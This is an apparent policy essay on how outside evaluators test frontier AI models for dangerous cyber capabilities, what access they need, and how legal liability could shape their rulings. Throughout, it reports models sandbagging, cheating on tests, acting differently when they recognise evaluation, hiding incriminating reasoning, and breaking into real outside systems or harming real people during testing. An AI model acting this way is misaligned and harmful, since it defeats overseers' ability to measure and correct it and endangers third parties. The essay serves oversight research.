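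In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't assess a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access lets them see or change some of its inner workings, and white-box access gives them full access to those workings.

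### From queries to the company's private models

Ordinary queries are enough to catch an obvious crossing. An evaluator who sees a model build a working attack knows it has that ability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because nobody can try every prompt and the result depends on how good the evaluator's prompts are.

Clearing a model might take far more querying than an ordinary customer's account allows. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than once in 200 attempts, an evaluator has to see it fail about 600 times in a row. OpenAI's Astra took 29 hours to build its browser attack. If every attempt took that long, an evaluator with three days would need to run about 300 copies of the model at once, and one with four weeks would need 26. Even 600 failures would be weak evidence if the tests used bad tools.

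A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. Evaluators need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and must be able to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Otherwise, they could mistake a refusal for inability and miss that the model has crossed the threshold. If they also have to judge the safeguards, they need the final version with all safeguards switched on. UK AISI could not check that version of GPT-5.5.

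Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An evaluator who reads it alongside a full log of the model's actions can avoid both kinds of wrong ruling. The reasoning may show that a model failed on purpose, which would otherwise lead the evaluator to miss a crossing. It may also show that a success overstates the model's ability. An evaluator who saw Astra's perfect benchmark score, but not that it had solved one task from memory, might order a false halt.

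Cheating causes the same problem. UK AISI uses a monitor to search its test logs for cheating, and treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. In one cyber test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems.

However, written reasoning is becoming less useful. OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes and less likely to include anything incriminating. The think tank IAPS recommends keeping written reasoning readable, and warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that competition may push developers towards designs that abandon it.

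Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen data, can bring out abilities that no prompt revealed. It is therefore a good way to avoid missing a crossing, especially if customers could fine-tune the model themselves or thieves could steal it. It can also cause a false halt, because enough practice on attack techniques might teach a model something it could not do before. Evaluators could check for this by giving the same training to an older model that is clearly below the threshold. If the older model also became dangerous, the training would be the more likely cause.

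Some of the most useful evidence about a model that hides its abilities may be in its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. Researchers can build probes that look for patterns in them, such as signs that the model thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model openly mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but probes found unspoken signs of the same suspicion in 6.5%. An evaluator who had only the written reasoning would have missed most of this.

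A more limited form of access shows the probability the model gives each possible next word. If a model would make a dangerous choice once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator would need tens of thousands of runs to measure that rate by sampling, but could read it directly from the probabilities. This method works best for single choices and helps much less with a 29-hour attack made up of thousands of steps.

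Training records can help show whether a model got a high score by memorizing the answers. With Astra, an evaluator with access to the training data could have searched it for each of the benchmark's flaws, which would help prevent a false halt. Records of computing use help prevent a missed crossing, since a large amount of computing not explained by any known model might have been used for one the evaluator has never seen.

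The company's other records can also reveal things the company has missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered another set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

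Staff know much that is never written down, such as which tests they abandoned and what a model now does in their daily work. A researcher might mention an alarming result that the company's report left out, or explain that an impressive one came from a broken test. Interviews can therefore help an evaluator avoid missing a crossed threshold or wrongly declaring one crossed. Employees may be reluctant to embarrass their employer, so the evaluator should choose whom to interview and talk to them without a manager present.

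An evaluator could have all this access and still examine the wrong model. Developers keep unfinished versions, research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the best-known model is safe but misses a riskier one elsewhere. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. To avoid missing a crossing, an evaluator needs a list of all the developer's most capable models and a way to check whether it is complete.

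### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to conclude

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each one gives the auditor more access and supports a stronger conclusion:

| Level | Time and access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks or a few months; queries to several versions, written reasoning, filters that can be switched off | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
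| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; some model internals, samples of training data and logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Secret models, and problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; all models and their internals, detailed accounts of computing use | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
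| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is obeying agreed restrictions even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The AAL-1 conclusion would be far too weak for a rule-out standard. An auditor could find "no evidence" in three weeks even if the model had crossed the threshold, and at this level the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it can't see. An AAL-1 audit could still justify a halt if the auditor found a dangerous ability.

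AAL-2 is much better for judging a particular model because it gives the auditor time to try stronger elicitation and look for deliberate underperformance. But a promise to pause training also covers models the company might not mention, and an auditor cannot confirm that no such models exist at levels below AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. A binding ruling on whether training may continue would therefore need some methods that they did not consider ready.

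### What evaluators have received

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only query the models, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few government institutes had seen written reasoning or internal documents, and access to model internals was very rare.

The evaluators also had little time. The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo had three days with Astra a year later. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they normally can't design new tests, build better tools for the model or repeat a test that went wrong.

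The version of a model that outside evaluators test may not be the one that matters. UK AISI first examined an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and a LessWrong commentary, *cyber lack of security and ai governance*, notes a substantial gap between its abilities and those of the final model. A clearance based on the early version would have revealed little about the final one. UK AISI had better access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it tested that model without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models.

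Companies have sometimes given evaluators assurances instead of evidence. In 2025, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That is useful to know, but an evaluator cannot check it without seeing those results.

Publication rights are hard to compare because the contracts are usually confidential. Some developers' system cards don't even name the outside testers. UK AISI has published its own findings, including the unwelcome ones about Astra. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic, but not most of its best evidence.

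The embedded programmes that began in 2026 are a large improvement on this record. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI would be long enough for an AAL-2 audit if the access were deep enough. But so far, evaluators have received longer and deeper access mainly for general reviews of a company. Those who test a particular model before launch may still have only a few days.

### Access while a model is still in training

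Any testing window tied to a release comes too late for a pause in training, including the 45 days in one of Senator Warner's bills and the 20 business days in the European Code. By the time the window opens, the developer has trained the model and may have been using it internally for months, though an evaluator can still recommend against releasing it.

To rule earlier, the evaluator needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This is not an unusual request, since even AAL-1 includes access to several of them. But training continues during the test, so if an evaluator spends four weeks on a checkpoint, the ruling will be about a model that is four weeks out of date.

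The developer could stop training until the evaluator ruled, but doing this at every checkpoint would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to run a quick test on each checkpoint and a full one only when the score came close to the threshold. The cut-off for the quick test would have to be low enough to allow for what the model might learn before the full test ended. Early checkpoints may also look weaker than they are, because the developer has not yet trained them to use tools or work through long tasks. Fine-tuning them would give the evaluator a rough idea of what the finished model could do.

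Another natural point for an outside check is just before a developer lets its own staff use a new model. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an internal alignment evaluation at this stage. An outside evaluator could rule on capability at the same point without adding a stage.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with full access and enough time could still get a misleading result, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

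A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's findings on evaluation awareness. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The institute also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

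A model whose reasoning mentions that it might be in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure doesn't show how far off the results were. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect directly in an earlier model, o3, by editing its reasoning. When they removed passages about being tested, the share of runs with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

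There is some evidence that the effect has grown. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line only lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

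Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect of this awareness.

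A model that knows it is being tested can fail a hacking task on purpose, but it can't fake a working attack on a hardened browser. For a capability threshold, evaluation awareness therefore casts more doubt on a decision to clear a model than on a decision to halt. It is much less clear whether models already hold back on capability tests without being told to, and Astra did so only when instructed to.

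Tests of behaviour can go wrong in the other direction, because a model may do something terrible when it believes nobody real will suffer. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way about the real people it attacked during UK AISI's testing in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its reasons for thinking these people were simulated were invalid. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

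Developers have the same problem, since their staff test the same models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Anthropic and UK AISI also disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two candidate explanations as better training and awareness of the test. If the two organizations can't agree after each investigated the same serious incident, a few days of outside testing before a launch will not settle the question.

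Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a developer can do more about this than an outsider who can only query the model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need them. UK AISI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by simulating realistic working environments. This helps, but models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so evaluators probably need both realistic tests and the developer's tools.

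### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Deeper access could make a model easier to steal. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to words, and Charnock and colleagues warn that fuller access might in extreme cases let someone reconstruct the weights. A malicious evaluator could also ask a helpful-only model for help with an attack.

Most of this access doesn't require handing over the weights. Evaluators can fine-tune a model or study its activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive work, they can go to the company and use monitored devices in a secure room, with accounts that expire when the job is done. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms" to share secrets with a small group of approved people. Background checks would reduce the risk further but would also shrink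 an already small pool of evaluators.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually be a better solution. An evaluator can run a test inside one without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test. That would help evaluators keep their tests secret from one model to the next. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried the method, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

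Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators who work for several developers can't forget what they have learned. Companies can limit the problem by requiring confidentiality agreements or showing each evaluator only part of the evidence. But secrecy is a better reason to restrict what evaluators publish than what they see. For example, Anthropic redacted its public risk report on Mythos Preview but showed the missing text to an internal team assigned to challenge it. An outside evaluator could work under similar rules, and an oversight body could check the evaluator's unredacted ruling.

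Delay is a more serious objection to long tests, but companies can avoid some of it by starting earlier. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August and released the model on 3 September, 20 business days counting both dates. Apollo could have had the full period recommended in Europe without delaying the release. Twenty days of testing would still take up staff time, and the model might change during that time. A dedicated contact at the company and standard contracts would reduce the burden somewhat.

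Outside testing can also hurt people. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute then stopped its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. OpenAI was deciding whether Astra was Critical during those weeks. If the release had needed the institute's clearance, the tests would have had to run elsewhere or the model would have had to wait.

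Outside evaluators can fail to contain a model, but OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows that a developer can make the same kind of mistake. Rather than leaving testing to companies, this risk is a reason to limit how many organisations hold a model without safeguards, and to require the same standard of containment from all of them.

### The minimum for a cyber ruling

Apollo Research wrote its list of minimum access with loss of control in mind. An evaluator ruling on a cyber threshold would need most of the same things, along with far more computing power and a way to check for memorised flaws. The following would be roughly an AAL-2 audit of the model, with some of the checks on hidden models from AAL-3:

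| Access | Minimum for a cyber ruling | Wrong ruling it helps to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model versions | The most capable version, without refusals or filters, plus the release version if safeguards are in question | Missed crossing |
| Queries | Enough computing for hundreds of long attempts, with the developer's best tools | Missed crossing |
| Reasoning and logs | The complete, unedited text of every attempt | Both |
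| Fine-tuning | Further training on the developer's servers, with an older model for comparison | Missed crossing |
| Internals | Activations, and any tool the developer used to reduce evaluation awareness | Missed crossing |
| Training data | A search for the flaws and solutions used in the tests | False halt |
| Company records and staff | All internal cyber results, including abandoned tests, and private interviews | Both |
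| Internal models | A list of the most capable models and large training runs, checked against computing records | Missed crossing |
| Time | Checkpoints during training, then at least 20 business days with a nearly final model | Both |
| Publication | The ruling and its reasons, without a developer veto, and the full evidence for an oversight body | Both, by letting others find mistakes |

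## Who is liable when a ruling is wrong

Even an evaluator with all this access will sometimes be wrong, and somebody may sue. If it clears a model that has crossed the threshold and criminals use that model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients may want compensation. If it halts a harmless model, the developer may sue for lost business, and its investors may try to sue too.

A developer that is wrongly halted is much better placed to sue the evaluator than the victims of a missed crossing are. The developer knows at once that the halt is costing it money, and it usually has a contract with the evaluator. The victims may be harmed only years later, and they would have to prove that the evaluator was careless, that a careful evaluator would have found the crossing, and that a halt would have prevented the harm. An evaluator whose ruling isn't binding has a good defence on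 the last point, because the developer could have carried on anyway. Giving an evaluator the final decision therefore increases its legal exposure.

### What a private evaluator owes to strangers

A stranger has no contract with the evaluator, so under American negligence law they must first show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. If it didn't, their negligence claim fails even if the evaluator was careless.

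In the classic case, the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified in 1924 that a New York rubber importer was worth about $1.07 million, when the importer was insolvent. A junior accountant had accepted an entry of $706,843 for sales that never took place, and nobody seems to have checked it against the invoices. A finance company called Ultramares relied on the certificate, lent the importer money and lost it. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

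Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, agreed that the audit could be called negligent, but held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care, because otherwise one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They had given the importer 32 copies of the balance sheet without knowing who would see them. Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case in which public weighers were liable to a buyer of beans because the whole purpose of their certificate was to inform that buyer. He also left accountants liable to strangers for fraud, which includes claiming to know something they don't.

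Ultramares had lost money, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, has different rules for the two kinds of harm:

| Rule | Kind of harm | When a careless evaluator may be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 552, negligent misrepresentation | Financial | It meant its information to guide a limited group in a certain kind of transaction, and they relied on it |
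| Section 311, negligent information | Physical | Someone reasonably relied on its false information, and this injured them or others whom the evaluator should have expected to endanger |
| Section 324A, assumed duties | Physical | It took on work that it should have seen was necessary to protect others, and it increased the risk, took over a duty its client owed them, or caused harm because someone relied on it |

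The Supreme Court of California adopted the first rule for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). If an evaluator published a clearance to reassure a developer's business customers, a customer who lost money might be covered by this rule, but an investor who happened to read the clearance probably wouldn't be. Section 552 sets a broader rule for anyone with a public duty to provide information. They can be liable to everyone the duty was meant to protect, in the transactions it covers. A law requiring evaluators to publish rulings could therefore expand the group they are liable to, which Cardozo kept small.

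People injured with a model's help would probably rely on section 324A, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted in *Ricci v. Quality Bakers of America Co-Op. Inc* (1983). An evaluator that merely fails to notice a danger may not have increased it, but the victims have a better argument if its clearance restarts a paused training run. Their argument would also be stronger if the law transferred the ruling from the developer to the evaluator, because the evaluator would then have taken over the developer's job.

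Even so, victims often lose such cases. In *Grogan v. Uggla*, a guest fell when a deck railing gave way and sued the home inspector, who had failed to report that the railing was unsafe. The Tennessee Supreme Court ruled for the inspector. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the heirs of a man who had died of cancer argued that Underwriters Laboratories had undertaken to protect him from asbestos by certifying the small appliances he repaired. The company won because it showed that it had never taken on that task. California's highest court had earlier applied section 324A to research on the toxicity of silicone in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), and the company that did the research won too.

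An evaluator runs a greater legal risk by misstating a fact than by making a poor judgement. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1967), the complaint alleged that Underwriters Laboratories had let a manufacturer label an extinguisher as tested to 500 pounds of pressure when nobody had done the test. An AI evaluator that reported 600 test attempts after making 60 would be open to a similar claim.

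These cases give evaluators a strong reason to limit what they claim. Signing "We tested for three weeks and found no evidence of this ability" is much safer than signing "this model is below the threshold", but a body that makes threshold rulings has to give the second kind of answer.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap homemade silicone gel instead of the approved kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants with the European CE safety mark. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A French government inspection uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, PIP had sold almost a million defective implants worldwide, and there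 were an estimated 400,000 victims. Many of the victims sued TÜV because PIP had gone into liquidation.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German implant patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts referred questions about European law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court said that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide when a careless certifier owed them compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

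French courts took longer and reached a different result. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision, and France's highest court revived the case in 2018, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). Meanwhile, in a separate case, TÜV had been ordered to deposit €60 million towards possible compensation for 20,000 women. TÜV called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

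In February 2021, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. PIP had clearly bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and the judges thought a proper check would have revealed this. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million in total. If all of the estimated 400,000 victims received the same amount, the total would be €1.2 billion.

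On 25 May 2023, France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, confirmed that TÜV was at fault (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*). The judges noted that the auditors had seen accounts showing too little approved gel, and in 2004 none at all, which should have led to a surprise inspection. The auditors of TÜV's French subsidiary had also played down the problems they did find, recommended keeping the certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP. Women outside the European Union could claim compensation, and so could women whose only injury was anxiety about their implants.

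TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) replies that PIP hid the evidence systematically, and that a certifier's job was to check PIP's procedures, not the finished implants. It adds, correctly, that the criminal courts had treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, but an auditor who was deceived may also have been careless. The judges sent the cases back to an appeal court in Lyon, which could award different amounts. Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, thousands of women were still waiting for individual medical assessments.

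For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of the missing gel might be records of heavy computing use that none of the developer's known models explains. An evaluator who saw those records and asked no questions would closely resemble TÜV's auditors. Liability could therefore make evaluators wary of deep access, since seeing more gives a court more to blame them for missing. The European court's approach partly avoids this by expanding the certifier's duty when it finds a warning sign. AI law would also need to forbid evaluators from refusing to look.

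Evaluators who now spend months inside AI companies should worry about the criticism of TÜV's closeness to PIP, because a friendly email that seems harmless when it is sent could be damaging evidence after a disaster.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to who would have to pay, because TÜV was a large company and the manufacturer that committed the fraud was bankrupt. An AI developer would usually be far richer than its evaluator, so victims would have little reason to sue METR or Apollo Research unless the clearance protected the developer from liability or the developer had also gone bankrupt.

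### When the evaluator is the US government

Government evaluators have much stronger protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", which broadly means a decision that requires a judgement about public policy.

In 1973, a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed more than 120 people. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the airline and victims' families argued that American aviation officials had certified the aircraft without checking that its waste bin could contain a fire. The officials left most of the inspection to manufacturers and made only spot checks. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims, holding that the discretionary function exception covered both the choice of a spot-check system and the officials' decisions about which parts to check.

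*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows the limit of this protection. A two-month-old baby took an oral polio vaccine, caught polio and became almost completely paralysed. His family said that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and that they had released a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed and set out a two-part test:

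1. Did the officials have a choice? If a law or rule told them exactly what to do, they had no discretion to protect.
2. If they had a choice, was it the kind of policy judgement that Congress wanted to keep out of the courts?

Suppose CAISI had 20 days to test a model and spent only three on biology because it thought the cyber risk was greater. If the model then helped someone make a pathogen, the government would probably be immune under *Varig*. But if a law required 20 days of testing and CAISI cleared the model after three, the victims could rely on *Berkovitz*. Pre-registered criteria with the force of law would make it easier to hold a government evaluator to account, but they would also give the agency a reason to keep its criteria vague.

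Even a claim that passed this test might fail, because the Act also excludes claims for misrepresentation. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), where a home buyer had relied on a negligent government appraisal, that this exclusion covers careless mistakes. Victims would try to show that, like the vaccine case, theirs was about careless testing rather than a misleading clearance.

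A developer would have just as much trouble recovering money after a false halt, since the Act also excludes claims for interference with contracts. It might instead argue that the halt was a taking of its property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. The developer's best remedy would probably be a court order lifting the halt, which the FRONTIER Act would let it seek.

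Britain has no equivalent statutory exception, and its courts decide case by case whether a public inspector owes a duty of care. They are reluctant to find one when the loss is financial. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), a bungee-jumping operator lost his claim against a safety inspector whose advice had led local councils to stop his business. A developer halted by mistake would be in roughly the same position. An inspector who passes something dangerous is more likely to be liable if someone is hurt. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the court held that an aircraft inspector owed a duty of care to a passenger whose plane had crashed.

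A European Union member state can owe compensation for a sufficiently serious breach of an EU rule that gives people rights. Otherwise, national law mostly governs claims against public bodies, so liability varies by country. Such claims can succeed, as in the December ruling reported in Euronews' *German court says federal government liable for COVID vaccine injury claims* (2026).

### How rating agencies refused to sign

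If liability is heavy enough, private evaluators can stop giving the opinions that the law requires. American credit-rating agencies did this in the summer of 2010.

A company selling securities to the American public has to file an offering document, and experts who let it quote their opinions there can be liable to investors if those opinions are misleading. An expert can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for its opinion. Rating agencies were exempt from this rule for decades. After they gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis, Congress removed the exemption in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

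When Congress made the rating agencies more accountable on paper, they refused to let issuers use their ratings in the documents. But another rule required the documents for certain securities backed by loans, such as car loans, to include ratings. Issuers couldn't comply with both, and the public market for new securities of this kind froze. On 22 July, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Ford's finance arm that it could leave the ratings out for six months. In November the staff extended this indefinitely, so investors received documents without the ratings.

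The agencies kept rating securities, and investors could still find the ratings elsewhere. They refused only to take responsibility for the ratings where the law made them liable for doing so. AI evaluators could likewise keep testing models and publishing findings but decline to sign a clearance.

The effect of a boycott by evaluators would depend on whether developers needed clearance to continue. If they did, the boycott would halt all of them, and the government would come under great pressure to drop the requirement, as the Commission did within a day. If developers could continue without clearance, the requirement would quietly stop working. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, two or three refusals might be enough to cause either outcome.

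### A $2 million fee and a $1 billion claim

An inspector's possible liability can be far larger than its fee. In June 1984, the American Bureau of Shipping certified a converted cruise ship, the *Sundancer*. Less than two weeks later, the ship struck a rock off Canada and sank. The Bureau had failed to report holes in a bulkhead and missing valves, which let water spread through the ship.

In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (Pratt, 1993), a ship's owners sued the Bureau, which had inspected the ship, for $264 million. That was about 3,100 times the Bureau's $85,000 fee, and the court treated the gap as strong evidence that neither side had meant the Bureau to bear such a risk. (The opinion's closing line puts the ratio at 700, but its own figures give about 3,100.) The court also held that the owners remained responsible for the ship, so they couldn't blame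 the inspector for failing to find its defects. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model caused a disaster should find it hard to sue the evaluator that had cleared it. Pratt said that an injured outsider who had relied on a certificate would be in a different position.

Spain later sued the Bureau for $1 billion over the *Prestige* oil tanker spill, but a court dismissed the claim, according to FreightWaves' *Court throws out Spain lawsuit against ABS*. *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability* warns that claims after such spills can far exceed a ship certifier's wealth and the insurance it can buy.

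An AI evaluator's exposure might look like this. Suppose it charges $2 million for a ruling and has $20 million in assets and insurance. Of the models it clears, 2% have really crossed the threshold, and each of those has a 5% chance of leading to a successful claim for $1 billion. The expected claim for each clearance is:

0.02 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $1 million

An insurer covering the full risk would therefore have to charge at least half the fee. If the evaluator missed 10% of crossings among the models it cleared, the fair premium would be $5 million. Nobody has enough data to tell which figure is right. For a disaster on the scale OpenAI's framework describes, say $200 billion, the premium would be $200 million even at the lower rate.

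However, the evaluator has only $20 million to lose, so its own expected loss is $20,000 per clearance. Victims of a $1 billion disaster would recover 2% of their losses from the evaluator. Full liability could bankrupt a small evaluator while giving it little financial reason to be careful.

Unequal exposure to lawsuits could affect a close case. Using the same numbers, suppose a developer has a 50% chance of suing successfully after a false halt and victims have only a 5% chance after a missed crossing, with either claim worth at least everything the evaluator has. The evaluator's expected cost is then $10 million for a false halt and $1 million for a missed crossing. If it cared only about lawsuits, it would apply the usual rule for weighing the two errors to these costs, and would halt only when it was more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of a crossing.

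| Who can sue | Cost to the evaluator of a false halt | Cost of a missed crossing | It halts when a crossing is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and victims | $10 million | $1 million | More than 91% likely |
| Developer only | $10 million | Nothing | Certain, if then |
| Victims only | Nothing | $1 million | Possible at all |
| Victims in full, developer up to $100,000 | $50,000 | $1 million | More than about 5% likely |
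| Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Liability gives no reason to prefer either ruling |

The figures are invented, and real evaluators also care about their reputations and about preventing disasters. But the first row plausibly describes what happens if lawmakers do nothing, since developers are richer, quicker to notice a loss and easier to identify than future victims. The third row shows the risk of overcorrecting, because an evaluator that only victims could sue would face the least legal risk if it halted everything.

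The fourth row gives about the same cut-off as a policy that treats a missed crossing as 20 times worse than a false halt. A legislature could therefore get roughly the caution it wants by adjusting the two kinds of exposure separately. A low cap on the developer's claims would at least move the cut-off toward more caution.

### Whether clearance protects the developer

A developer will naturally want an outside ruling to protect it in court. If an official evaluator said that its model was below the threshold, it can ask why a jury should decide otherwise. The law could give clearance at least three different effects:

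- It could be evidence of care, which a jury weighs along with everything else. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule this way in negligence cases.
- It could create a presumption that the developer was careful, which a victim would have to overcome.
- It could block the claim completely.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) is the leading example of the third effect. In 1996, a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter before Medtronic sold it. For medical devices, federal law stops states from imposing safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court held that this law blocked Riegel's claims that the catheter's design and labelling were unsafe.

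The depth of the review mattered a great deal. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims about a device that went through a quicker review, in which the FDA spent about 20 hours mainly checking whether the device was similar to one already on sale. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it also allowed a claim about the warnings on an FDA-approved drug, because the law on drugs has no equivalent clause. A developer could hardly argue that three days of testing by an outside evaluator should count as a 1,200-hour review.

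A patient in Riegel's position might have no one to sue. *Riegel* blocks most claims against the manufacturer, and *Varig* would usually protect the agency that approved the device. If Congress copied both rules for AI, moving the ruling from the developer to CAISI would eliminate most of the liability rather than transfer it to CAISI. Patients can still sue a device maker for violating federal requirements, but a similar exception for AI wouldn't help someone whose complaint was that the evaluator had cleared a dangerous model.

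The certificates in the early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers a legal shield without a government ruling. The argument for this is that developers will only volunteer for demanding tests if they get something in return. But developers would then choose certifiers for the legal protection, and the certifier that offered it on the easiest terms would attract the most business. The final law has no such shield. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would instead have protected developers from some claims over errors by AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, if the developers published enough about their models.

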